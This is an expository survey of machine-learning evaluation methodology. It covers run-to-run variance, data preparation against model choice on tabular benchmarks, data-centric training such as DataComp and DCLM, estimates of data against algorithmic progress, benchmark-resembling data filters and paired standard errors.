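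Bouthillier and colleagues estimated that the average published improvement on their benchmarks was 2.0 times the standard deviation of a single result. Under their formula, two independent results with equal variance must differ by about 2.3 standard deviations to pass a 5% significance test, so an average improvement measured with one run per model would fall just short. Testing both models on the same items makes smaller differences detectable, because some of the sampling error cancels out.

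Researchers often repeat an experiment with new starting values and average the results, but this does little to reduce the effect of other sources of chance. On RTE, the task where this method worked best, 100 such runs estimated average performance only about as precisely as two runs that varied everything, including the tuning. Bouthillier and colleagues also recommend using multiple random splits, though these don't address Søgaard and colleagues' objection about new sources of text.

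When researchers fine-tune language models, scores can vary more between training runs than sampling error would predict. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports about twice the predicted variation on a 1,000-item benchmark. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), accuracy on RTE had a variance of 18.2 over five runs, a standard deviation of about 4 points.

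When people compare finished models, the training data is fixed, so the choice of test items is usually the main source of uncertainty. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) ran a vision-language model three times with different random seeds and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks checked. It warns against using those deviations to judge whether two models differ, because all three runs used the same test items.

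## Data preparation against model choice on tabular data

Tabular data is information in rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet. Each row is a case, such as an insurance claim, and each column, or feature, records one fact about every case. A model predicts one column from the others. Two families of models have long competed on such data. Gradient-boosted trees, implemented in programs such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, add up the predictions of many small decision trees, each trained to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. Neural networks, which dominate image and text processing, have been less successful on tables, which mix numbers, categories and missing values.

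Published comparisons disagree about whether tree-based models or neural networks do better on tabular data. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists three studies from 2022 that favoured trees and four from 2021 to 2024 that favoured neural networks. The studies used different datasets, and one used only five.

Researchers also tend to give every dataset the same basic preparation, such as filling missing values with the column's average. Practitioners usually add feature engineering, in which they build more informative columns from the raw ones, such as price per square metre from price and area, or the difference between a payment and the customer's average payment. A model could in principle learn these relationships from the raw columns, but with limited data it often doesn't.

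### Ten Kaggle competitions

Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (*A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, 2024) measured how much this preparation matters. They took ten datasets from Kaggle, a website where companies offer prizes for the best predictions, and reproduced one highly ranked team's data preparation for each. Kaggle still scores new predictions against the hidden test answers, so they could see what share of the original participants each model would have beaten.

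The researchers compared seven models under three kinds of data preparation. The standard kind fills gaps and removes constant columns. The second adds the experts' feature engineering. The third, test-time adaptation, also uses the test rows, without their answers, to build the new columns. For example, it may count how often a category appears in the training and test rows together. This is realistic only when the cases to predict arrive in batches, and it applied to six of the ten datasets. The researchers also tested each model with no tuning of its settings, with 20 tuning trials and with 100.

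These are the average leaderboard positions after 100 trials, calculated from the published results. A position of 90% means that the model beat about 90% of participants. For the four datasets without a test-time version, the last column uses the feature engineering result:

| Model | Type | Standard | Feature engineering | Test rows also used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Trees | 78.7% | 88.5% | 97.0% |
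| XGBoost | Trees | 67.7% | 90.1% | 97.5% |
| LightGBM | Trees | 62.2% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| MLP-PLR | Neural network | 60.3% | 82.0% | 90.7% |
| FTTransformer | Neural network | 59.4% | 80.9% | 90.6% |
| GRANDE | Hybrid | 51.9% | 80.8% | 82.6% |
| ResNet | Neural network | 44.4% | 62.3% | 64.1% |

To separate the effects, Tschalzev and colleagues fitted a regression to all 546 results, allowing each dataset its own average:

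| Change | Effect on leaderboard position | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feature engineering | 20.1 points | 16.4 to 23.8 |
| 100 tuning trials instead of none | 12.5 points | 8.5 to 16.5 |
| 20 tuning trials instead of none | 8.5 points | 4.5 to 12.5 |
| Also using the test rows | 8.0 points | 3.4 to 12.6 |
| Model choice | 0.4 points | -2.7 to 3.4 |

The 0.4 points for model choice mainly measures how much someone who already uses CatBoost would gain by switching to the best model in each setting, because the regression codes CatBoost as -1, the best model as 1 and the rest as 0. It doesn't mean that all models are equally good. With standard preparation, CatBoost averaged 34 points above ResNet, more than feature engineering added.

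Feature engineering brought most of the models closer together. Leaving out ResNet, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank from 27 points to 9. Tschalzev and colleagues report that rankings changed considerably, which is true within individual datasets but not of the averages. XGBoost overtook CatBoost in the average positions, and the other five models kept their places. The best model changed on six of the ten datasets, and the rank correlation between the models' order before and after feature engineering averaged about 0.7, ranging from 0.2 to 0.9. The researchers ran each combination only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

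CatBoost lost its lead because it does some feature engineering itself. It converts categories into statistics about the outcome and combines categorical columns. The other models caught up when they received similar columns from the experts.

### The insurance claims dataset

The largest effect was on the dataset from a 2016 competition in which the insurer BNP Paribas Cardif asked participants to sort claims into two groups. The dataset has about 114,000 rows each for training and testing. Of its 132 columns, 19 contain categories, and one of those has 18,210 different values, many of which can appear in only a few rows.

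The expert solution combined the categories from two, three or even eleven columns. It also rounded numbers so that it could treat them as categories. Then it applied target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of the rows in that category. A row must not contribute its own answer to its code, so the solution divided the training data into parts and calculated each row's code from the other parts. In the simplest version, if $R_i$ is the set of rows outside row $i$'s part that have the same category, and $y_r$ is the outcome of row $r$, the code is

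$$\text{code}_i = \frac{1}{|R_i|}\sum_{r \in R_i} y_r.$$

The competition used log loss, which punishes confident wrong predictions most. Tschalzev and colleagues reversed it so that higher is better:

| Model | Position, standard | Position, feature engineering | Reversed log loss, standard | Reversed log loss, feature engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 98.6% | 99.6% | 0.561 | 0.569 |
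| XGBoost | 58.7% | 99.2% | 0.544 | 0.566 |
| LightGBM | 49.9% | 99.2% | 0.542 | 0.565 |
| MLP-PLR | 36.2% | 99.2% | 0.536 | 0.566 |
| FTTransformer | 33.3% | 99.2% | 0.534 | 0.566 |
| ResNet | 30.1% | 99.1% | 0.532 | 0.565 |
| GRANDE | 18.5% | 99.6% | 0.505 | 0.569 |

With the experts' columns, even the weakest model beat CatBoost with standard preparation. The gap in log loss between the best and worst models shrank to about a twelfth. Target encoding was crucial for the tree models. XGBoost reached 99% with it, compared with 40% using its built-in handling of categories.

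Feature engineering helped less on other datasets. In competitions on classifying products and predicting employees' access rights, the best model did slightly worse with feature engineering unless the new columns were also computed from the test rows. AutoGluon, a system that automatically trains and combines many models, reached the top 1% in three competitions with only standard data preparation.

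Leaderboard positions can also make small gains look large. In a competition to predict bank customers' transactions, feature engineering raised the best position from the 51.8th percentile to the 96.2nd. The underlying score, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, rose only from 0.898 to 0.900.

The comparison also favours feature engineering, because the researchers picked solutions that had already ranked near the top among thousands of participants on the same hidden test sets, while they used off-the-shelf models. Ordinary feature engineering would probably add less than the 20 points seen with these excellent solutions.

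### Better predictions with the same labels

Feature engineering changes the models' predictions but, unlike correcting an answer key, leaves the labels as they are. Tschalzev and colleagues retrained every model on the engineered features, and each model's predictions improved on average.

The added information comes from human experts, who know or discover which combinations of columns matter. For the main feature engineering test, Tschalzev and colleagues kept only steps that a model could have learned from the training data alone. Whether the gain counts as an effect of data or of the algorithm therefore depends partly on whether a person or the algorithm performs the step. For example, target encoding counts as data preparation when a person adds it, but CatBoost does it as part of the algorithm.

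### Pretrained models and feature engineering

Since 2025, a third family has overtaken both trees and ordinary neural networks on the main leaderboard. Tabular foundation models are neural networks pretrained on many tables, often millions of artificial ones. Neuralk-AI's *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains how they work. The developers generate each training table from a random rule $\phi$, and the network learns to predict hidden answers from the labelled rows. Given a new table with labelled rows $D$, it estimates the answer $y^*$ for a new row $x^*$ by approximating

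$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \phi)\,p(\phi \mid D)\,d\phi,$$

an average over all the rules, weighted by how well each one fits the labelled rows. The network needs no further training or tuning for the new table.

TabArena is a regularly updated benchmark of 51 datasets with a leaderboard. When Erickson, Purucker and colleagues launched it in *TabArena* (2025), neural networks matched or beat boosted trees if the researchers tuned each model and combined several versions of it. Pretrained models already led on small datasets. By September 2026, the top ten contained only automated systems like AutoGluon and pretrained models with default settings, according to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026). Prior Labs makes the TabPFN models and has ties to two of TabArena's maintainers, but its competitor Neuralk-AI also reports that pretrained models are ahead of tuned trees.

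In early 2026, feature engineering could still lift an older model above newer ones. *TabPrep* (Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) automated three kinds of feature engineering: arithmetic combinations of numbers, statistics about categories, and treating combinations of numbers as categories. It added the resulting columns to the data for four models, including LightGBM and TabPFN-2.5. At least one of the four then beat the best earlier result on 24 of the 51 TabArena datasets. The count drops to 19 if the comparison includes two newer pretrained models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2. With the added columns, TabPFN-2.5 ranked above both newer models overall.

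Later tabular foundation models seem to need less data preparation. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?*, tried 26 preparation methods on successive versions of TabPFN and TabICL. On eight classification datasets, the best method for each dataset raised the F1 score by a median of 1.21 points for the first TabPFN, but only 0.25 for TabPFN-3. Wu and colleagues picked the best method after seeing the test results, so even these gains are optimistic. The typical method didn't help any version.

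On one dataset about aircraft wing noise, for example, TabPrep cut TabPFN-2.5's average error from 1.13 to 1.03, while TabPFN-3 had an error of 1.01 without it and 1.02 with it. Prior Labs has since dropped the built-in column transformations of earlier versions from TabPFN-3.5, which instead receives each value's rank within its column and a more detailed encoding of the number.

Two differences help reconcile the studies. Wu and colleagues used 13 datasets with at most 1,538 rows, while TabPrep's gains were especially large on datasets with 10,000 to 100,000 training rows. They also applied TabPrep to every dataset, whereas its developers let the tuning process leave it out where it didn't help. So newer models have reduced the benefit of generic preparation on small tables. Neither study gave the pretrained models columns that an expert had designed for a particular dataset, and such columns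 produced the largest gains in the Kaggle study.

### Which datasets get into the benchmark

Which model family wins still depends largely on the choice of datasets. TabArena's curators examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They kept one of the 11 datasets in a 2021 study that favoured neural networks, 12 of the 47 in a 2022 study that favoured trees, and one of the ten Kaggle datasets. A rejected dataset isn't necessarily faulty, since the curators also excluded datasets that were very large, had unsuitable licences or needed to be split by date.

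Excluding time-ordered data leaves out many practical problems. Tschalzev and colleagues started from 77 popular Kaggle competitions and found timestamps in 46 of the datasets. Purucker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IID*, therefore built BeyondArena, a set of 142 datasets with up to a million training rows. It includes splits by date and grouped splits, in which the test rows come from, for example, hospitals absent from the training data. Pretrained models did best on small tables with random splits. Tuned trees and neural networks did better on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 training rows. After the researchers accounted for grouping and table size, splits by date no longer put pretrained models at a significant disadvantage.

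The dataset properties that favour trees over ordinary neural networks are less clear. In *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026) looked for properties that explain the gap between the two on TabArena, but none remained significant after they corrected for the number tested.

Using more datasets doesn't show which model family is best either. Jiang and colleagues used a language model and automatic rules to select 3,030 datasets, and found no dominant family. They used default settings and an older version of TabPFN, which they could run on only 1,815 of the datasets. TabArena's curators reject this kind of automatic selection because most of their criteria require human judgement.

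TabPFN-3.5 has narrowed the remaining gaps and ranks first overall on BeyondArena, although tuned neural networks still lead on grouped, date-split and large data. Part of its improvement on grouped data may come from data preparation. For some of these datasets, Prior Labs let its models see the column that identifies the group, which BeyondArena's standard procedure removes. Purucker and colleagues had already tested that choice on the same kind of dataset and found a Kendall's $\tau$ of only 0.43 between the model rankings with and without the column.

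## Changing the training data while the model stays fixed

Most of the corrections described so far changed the test data. In other experiments, researchers vary the training data $S^{tv}$ while keeping the learning pipeline $\mathcal{P}$ and the test data $S^{o}$ fixed. They then compare the resulting gain with the gain from a better algorithm on the original training data.

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain and the education company Coursera, began campaigning for this kind of work in March 2021. In *The Data-Centric AI Approach With Andrew Ng*, Ng (2021) argued that developers could already download good enough code for many practical applications, so they should hold the code fixed and improve the data.

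Ng's main example is a steel plant that used a model to find 39 types of defect in pictures of steel sheets. The model was 76% accurate and the plant wanted 90%. Several teams spent months trying other architectures and settings on the same data, without improvement. An engineer from Ng's company Landing AI then worked on the data with the plant's staff, and accuracy rose above 90% in about two weeks.

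One of the faults concerned specks of lubricant, which appeared in about 30 of the roughly 10,000 images. Two people had drawn boxes around the specks in different ways. Either way would have been fine on its own, but using both gave the model contradictory examples.

Ng supports his advice with a result from learning theory. Suppose a fixed rule determines every label, for example that a pill is defective if it has a scratch longer than 2.5 mm. With $m$ training examples, a model's error can then fall in proportion to $1/m$. If the labels are noisy, it may fall only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples instead of ten. Consistency therefore matters most when examples are scarce. Ng recalls that at large internet companies, with a hundred million images, he could feed noisy data to the algorithm and let the errors average out.

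The steel case is weak evidence on its own, because it comes from a company that sells tools for improving data. Landing AI (2021) reports a starting accuracy of 70% to 80%, below that of the plant's human inspectors. If the plant also applied the new labelling rules to its test images, part of the gain came from more consistent test labels.

In a letter titled *Data-Centric AI Development*, Ng proposed a benchmark that would fix the code and let entrants change the data. According to Analytics India Magazine, his organisations ran such a contest from 17 June to 4 September 2021. Entrants received pictures of handwritten Roman numerals and a fixed model, a shortened ResNet-50, but the test set was secret. They could relabel, delete or add pictures and choose the split between training and validation, though Bescond notes a limit of 10,000 images in *How I Won the First Data-centric AI Competition*.

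### DataComp and DataComp-LM

Ng's contest used a tiny dataset compared with those behind modern image and language models. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) applied the same rule to a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants choose which image-caption pairs to keep, and the organisers' code then trains a CLIP model on them and tests it on 38 tasks.

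The best filter kept a pair only if an existing CLIP model ranked the match between picture and caption in the top 30% of the pool and the picture resembled images in ImageNet's training set. Only 1.4 billion pairs passed. Every model trained on 12.8 billion samples in total, so the model trained on the filtered set used each pair about nine times.

| Training data | Image network | Training compute | ImageNet accuracy |
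|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp pool, unfiltered | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 72.3% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 73.1% |
| OpenAI's private dataset | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 75.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-g/14 (larger) | 9× | 78.5% |
| DataComp pool, best filter | ViT-L/14 | 1× | 79.2% |

Filtering alone added 6.9 points. On LAION-2B, an older collection of captioned pictures, using a larger network and nine times the compute added 5.4 points. Replacing LAION-2B with the filtered pool added 6.1 points with the same network and compute. These models had not trained on ImageNet's labels.

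In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) did the same for language models. Their pool contains 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They fixed a training recipe at each of five scales, from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and scored the trained models on 53 tasks. Their main score, Core, averages scores on 22 of these tasks, with random guessing set to 0 and perfect answers to 100.

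Their best filter was a simple program called fastText, which classifies documents by their words and word pairs. The researchers trained it to tell examples of good text from random web pages, scored every page in a cleaned version of the pool and kept the top 10%. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, this raised Core from 27.5 to 30.2. When they instead kept the pages that other pages were most likely to link to, Core fell to 26.1.

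The choice of examples of good text mattered more than the type of filter. A language model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 35.7 when the examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were instructions and answers written for chatbots, plus popular explanations from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, also outperformed FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered collection. A model trained on 280 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline scored 50.8% on MMLU, while a model of the same size trained on as many tokens from FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. The DCLM-Baseline model also beat Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, which scored 45.8% after about seven times as much training compute. Li and colleagues could not repeat most runs, so their smaller differences are uncertain, but the 13.5-point gap between DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu is unlikely to be noise.

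### Seven recipes and seven datasets

DataComp and DataComp-LM measure improvements in data, but they don't show how much algorithms improved over the same years. Forecasters often split AI progress into growth in computing power and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what gets called algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI's newsletter called his argument the best one for this view.

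Millidge pointed out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture as Llama 2 but performs far better. He credited its training data, which are more plentiful and much closer to what people want models to do. He also cited how much AI companies pay for data. According to the newsletter, one supplier, Surge AI, has revenue of more than $1 billion. High spending shows that companies value data, but doesn't measure the data's effect on performance, and Millidge acknowledged that he was arguing mostly from experience. He suggested testing the effect directly by training old and new architectures on old and new datasets with the same compute.

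An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale, using one published model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and include changes to the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. The datasets run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which draws on the whole web and selects pages with a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

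Crossing them gives 49 combinations. The experimenters trained all of them with $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations each, and trained some at budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations. They adjusted the model's size to suit each budget. Then they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

To express a gain, they calculated how much less compute the newer recipe or dataset needs to reach the same score. The figures below are for $10^{19}$ operations:

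| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Newer dataset, 2019 recipe | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Newer recipe, 2019 dataset | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

The data gain is 3.24 times the recipe gain. Because these gains multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, and on that scale the data account for about two thirds of the combined gain.

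The last row complicates this division. Its 15-fold gain, which comes from compounding the yearly figure, is well below the 44-fold gain ($12.0 \times 3.7$) that changing both would give if the two gains were independent. The experimenters describe them as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect predicts 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a lot. Switching to the 2025 recipe adds only about a 1.25-fold gain if the 2025 dataset is already in use, while switching to the dataset after the recipe adds about a fourfold gain. The data contribute more in either order, but the margin is much smaller when the recipe changes first.

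Newer recipes and datasets did not always do better. GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, and the Pile dataset did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The experimenters ran each of the 49 combinations only once, and choosing a different recipe or dataset for a given year could have changed the result.

They argue that work on models still mattered, mainly because it made much larger training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, and memory and communication between chips become bottlenecks. A change that prevents a large run from failing may save almost no compute in a small one, and their largest runs used about half the compute of the smallest model in DataComp-LM. They also expect better data to help large models less, and note that many of the gains in the last two years came from reinforcement learning, which they did not test.

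*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, roughly estimates a more even split. It compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2's Core score for $73. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (6×), better data (8×), better learning algorithms (5×) and code better suited to the hardware (2.5×). Better data account for 45% of the saving not due to cheaper hardware, measured on a logarithmic scale. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the essay's account is plausible.

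### From LSTMs to transformers

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes most algorithmic progress to one change in architecture, from LSTMs to transformers. Before 2017, leading language models were often LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. Transformers, which underlie nearly all current language models, compare the tokens in a passage directly with one another.

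Gundlach and colleagues trained small models of both kinds and measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Part of the loss is unavoidable because text is never fully predictable. The rest falls as a power of the training compute $C$, roughly $aC^{-\alpha}$ for LSTMs and $bC^{-\beta}$ for transformers. Setting these equal gives the factor by which a transformer reduces the compute needed to match an LSTM trained with $C$ operations:

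$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, this factor grows with $C$ even without further improvements to the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77 at 2017 levels of compute and 352 at 2023 levels.

Their total efficiency gain for 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold. Besides the 352-fold gain from transformers, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed 3.7-fold. The remaining changes they counted, such as better normalisation and splitting a model into specialised "experts", contributed 2.6-fold. The 72% that they credit to transformers is a share of the logarithm:

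$$\frac{\ln 352}{\ln 3360} \approx 0.72$$

These figures rely on a long extrapolation. The LSTMs had at most 20.5 million parameters, and Epoch AI's newsletter notes that their training runs used less than $10^{17}$ operations. The 2023 level is $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, about 100,000 times as much. An earlier version of the paper put the total gain at 6,930-fold, about twice the current figure. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the fitted slopes by 25% in either direction, transformers and the better balance of model size and training text still accounted for most of the gain.

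### Whether the results conflict

The two experiments barely overlap:

| | Recipes crossed with datasets | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2019 to 2025 | 2012 to 2023 |
| Oldest model | GPT-2, a transformer | LSTM |
| Datasets compared | Seven | None |
| Compute for the main result | $10^{19}$ operations | $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, by extrapolation |
| Measure | Accuracy on ten benchmarks | Loss |
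| Main result | Data 12×, recipes 3.7× | Transformers 352× of 3,360× |

The starting date makes the largest difference. GPT-2 is already a transformer, so an experiment that starts with it cannot measure the 352-fold gain. Without that gain, Gundlach and colleagues' total falls to about 10-fold. The 2026 experiment also used a suitable model size for every recipe, so it leaves out the gain from balancing model size against the amount of training text.

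Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the dataset, so the 72% they attribute to the transformer is a share of the non-data improvements they counted. They cite evidence that most older web datasets differ in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, and that DCLM-Baseline may be ten times as efficient. Adding a threefold data gain to their total would lower the transformer's share to 64% and give data 12%. A tenfold gain would lower it to 56% and give data 22%, which would still leave the transformer far ahead over the whole period. These figures are rough because the data estimates come from benchmarks and the rest from loss.

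The two experiments differ on how much transformer recipes improved after 2017. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports that Gundlach and colleagues' updates to an early transformer gave a combined 1.3-fold gain, whereas going from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 gave a 3.7-fold gain. The experiments used different recipes and measures, so these results don't directly contradict each other. Both gains are much smaller than the gain from replacing LSTMs.

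Gundlach and colleagues found that most algorithms gave small gains. Some readers took this as support for Millidge, reasoning that data must explain the remaining progress. Fogelson, a co-author of the paper, rejected this inference in an online reply. The paper defines progress in terms of loss and is not meant to explain broader improvements in capability.

The comparison also depends on compute, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute while the advantage of filtered data may shrink. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's pool. They trained models of different sizes for different lengths of time on each version and measured loss on three separate collections of text.

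With little compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. With models of 330 million parameters or more and enough training, it gave better results than text from any of the five filters, even though two of the three test collections, C4 and FineWeb-Edu, consist of filtered web pages. The strictest filter, that of DCLM-Baseline, left about 2% of the sample, or 14 million tokens, so a long training run had to repeat the same text many times.

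Mohri and colleagues also took extra web pages, shuffled the words on each page and added them to the sample. This always harmed a model with 15 million parameters, but a model with 330 million eventually did better with most of the mixtures than with the original sample alone. Shuffled pages still show which words occur together, and the larger model could learn from that without becoming worse at modeling normal sentences.

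Developers still have reason to filter for now, because those with only enough compute to train on part of the web have to choose which pages to use, and the better pages are the obvious choice. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on the full 240-trillion-token pool might overtake training on data from one common filter at about $10^{30}$ operations. Forethought puts the largest current training runs at around $10^{26}$, or 10,000 times less. The estimate by Mohri and colleagues is uncertain because it is based on samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

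Some architectural improvements may also have had larger effects than these experiments show. Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant twofold gain from splitting models into experts. Forethought cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute, to 7-fold at $10^{22}$ operations in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ in the other. OLMo-2 does not use experts, so the 2026 experiment did not capture this gain.

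Epoch AI's newsletter concludes that better data and scale-dependent algorithms both matter. It adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data can explain this more easily than an old architecture that gains from scale.

### Training text that resembles the test

Choosing a measure is harder. Loss on a model's own dataset can't show which dataset is better, because some text is easier to predict. The 2026 experiment therefore used benchmarks, as DataComp and DataComp-LM did, but a filter can raise benchmark scores by selecting text that resembles the benchmark.

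DataComp's best filter did this openly by choosing pictures similar to ImageNet's training images. At the largest scale, adding this similarity condition to the caption filter raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.8 points and the average over all 38 tests by 1.3. With a pool of 128 million pairs, it raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.4 points, left the average unchanged and lowered the score for matching pictures with captions by 2.0. Ranking filters by ImageNet accuracy alone would have overstated the condition's usefulness.

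Text filters can do the same less visibly. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied classifiers like the one behind DCLM-Baseline. If $g$ is the probability of a document among the examples of good text and $w$ its probability among ordinary web pages, an ideal classifier gives it the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{g}{g + w}.$$

A document can score highly because it resembles the good examples or because it is unlike the rest of the web. Selecting by this score therefore favours the part of the good text that is least like ordinary web pages, rather than reproducing the good text as a whole.

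Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text selected in this way. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But for several collections of good text, the strictest filters made the models worse at predicting text from the same collection, and in two cases worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The filters had selected text that was closer to the benchmarks than to the good text as a whole. Using ARC-Easy as the good text gave the best ARC-Easy results.

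The researchers also looked for a more general kind of quality. Clean examples are easier to learn from, so training on a cleaner dataset should sometimes help a model even with messy text. They saw this when they deliberately mixed clean and corrupted documents, but not with text ranked by the classifiers. The classifiers seem to measure style and subject more than general quality.

A filter can also increase contamination. If it keeps 5% of all documents but every leaked benchmark question, those questions become 20 times as common in the remaining text. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, tested how four classifiers rank benchmark questions hidden among web pages. The DCLM classifier ranked them high enough that filtering with it could make them about 20 times as common. Gaperon's own classifier did not noticeably favour them.

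Leaked questions don't seem to explain DCLM-Baseline's results. Li and colleagues searched the dataset for MMLU questions that appeared with at least one of their answer options, removed the matching text and trained a new model. It scored 52.7% on MMLU, compared with 51.8% for the original. The search would miss reworded questions and text that is merely written in the style of an exam. But DCLM-Baseline's advantage extends beyond MMLU. Averaged over all 53 tasks, with scores scaled so that random guessing gets 0, a model trained on DCLM-Baseline scored 31.8, compared with 24.5 for one given the same amount of training on FineWeb-Edu.

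Wrong answer keys are a smaller problem here. Correcting a share $e$ of the keys can change the gap between two models by at most $2e$. MMLU-Redux estimates that 6.5% of MMLU questions have some fault, so corrections could narrow DCLM-Baseline's 13.5-point lead over FineWeb-Edu by at most 13 points, and would probably change it far less.

The choice of benchmarks matters more. In the 2026 experiment, the Pile probably did poorly because it includes legal opinions, patents, computer code and medical papers. The ten benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, which test little of that knowledge. Similarly, GPT-NeoX's recipe did worse than GPT-2's on the benchmarks at the largest budget, but better when the experimenters measured loss on FineWeb-Edu.

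Training data that resemble a test can still produce a real gain, because data that prepare a model for the questions people ask are useful. But the resemblance makes it hard to tell whether the model learned more or only became familiar with the format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' remedy is to train every model briefly on the same task examples before testing, which could help separate these two effects. If the 12-fold data gain shrank sharply after such training, much of it would have come from practice with the test format.

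## How to compare models on a benchmark with errors

A model can lead another on a benchmark because it is better, because the test happens to contain items that suit it, or because errors in the answer key favor it. A longer test reduces the effect of luck in the choice of items, but not the effect of errors in the key. If 5% of the answers are wrong and one model tends to repeat them, it has the same percentage-point advantage on 50,000 items as on 500. Statistics can show how much of a lead luck might explain, but finding out how much the errors contribute requires checking the answers.

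### Standard errors on 500 items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions its makers could have asked. The standard error of a score is then the sampling error described in the section on splits. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $n$ items, it is $SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

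If two models answer different questions, the standard error of the gap between them is $\sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$. If they answer the same questions, some of the sampling error cancels out, so it is better to compare them item by item. Let $u$ be the share of items that only model A gets right and $v$ the share that only model B gets right. A's lead is $u - v$, and its paired standard error is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{u + v - (u-v)^2}{n}}.$$

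Suppose that A gets 400 of 500 items right and B gets 380. The table gives two ways in which this could happen:

| | Models fail on similar items | Models fail on different items |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 350 | 320 |
| Only A right | 50 | 80 |
| Only B right | 30 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 70 | 40 |
| A's lead | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Paired standard error | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.5 to 7.5 | -0.6 to 8.6 |

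In both cases, A's own interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5% and B's from 72.3% to 79.7%. The intervals overlap, but A's lead is statistically significant in the left column.

The difference between two models can be significant even when their intervals overlap. At these scores, the intervals overlap until the gap reaches about 7 points. But a gap of 5.1 points would be significant even if the models had answered different questions, because chance rarely pushes one score to the top of its interval and the other to the bottom at the same time. Comparing the models question by question on the same questions lowers the threshold to 3.5 points in the left column.

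A lead that isn't significant doesn't prove a tie either. The interval in the right column includes zero, but it also includes a lead of 8 points. To show that two models are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference is negligible, then find that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses bounds of this kind.

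Many leaderboards publish only overall scores, not $u$ and $v$, but the paired standard error can often be estimated without them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error is about as large as one model's own standard error. At 80% accuracy on 500 items that is 1.8 points, so a lead has to be about 3.5 points to be significant.

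Language models can also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers per question reduces this variation. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of only 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to be told apart if researchers compare only overall scores, by 8 if they pair the results by question, and by 2 to 4 if they also average many answers. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, because its confidence intervals cover only variation between runs and leave out variation from the choice of questions.

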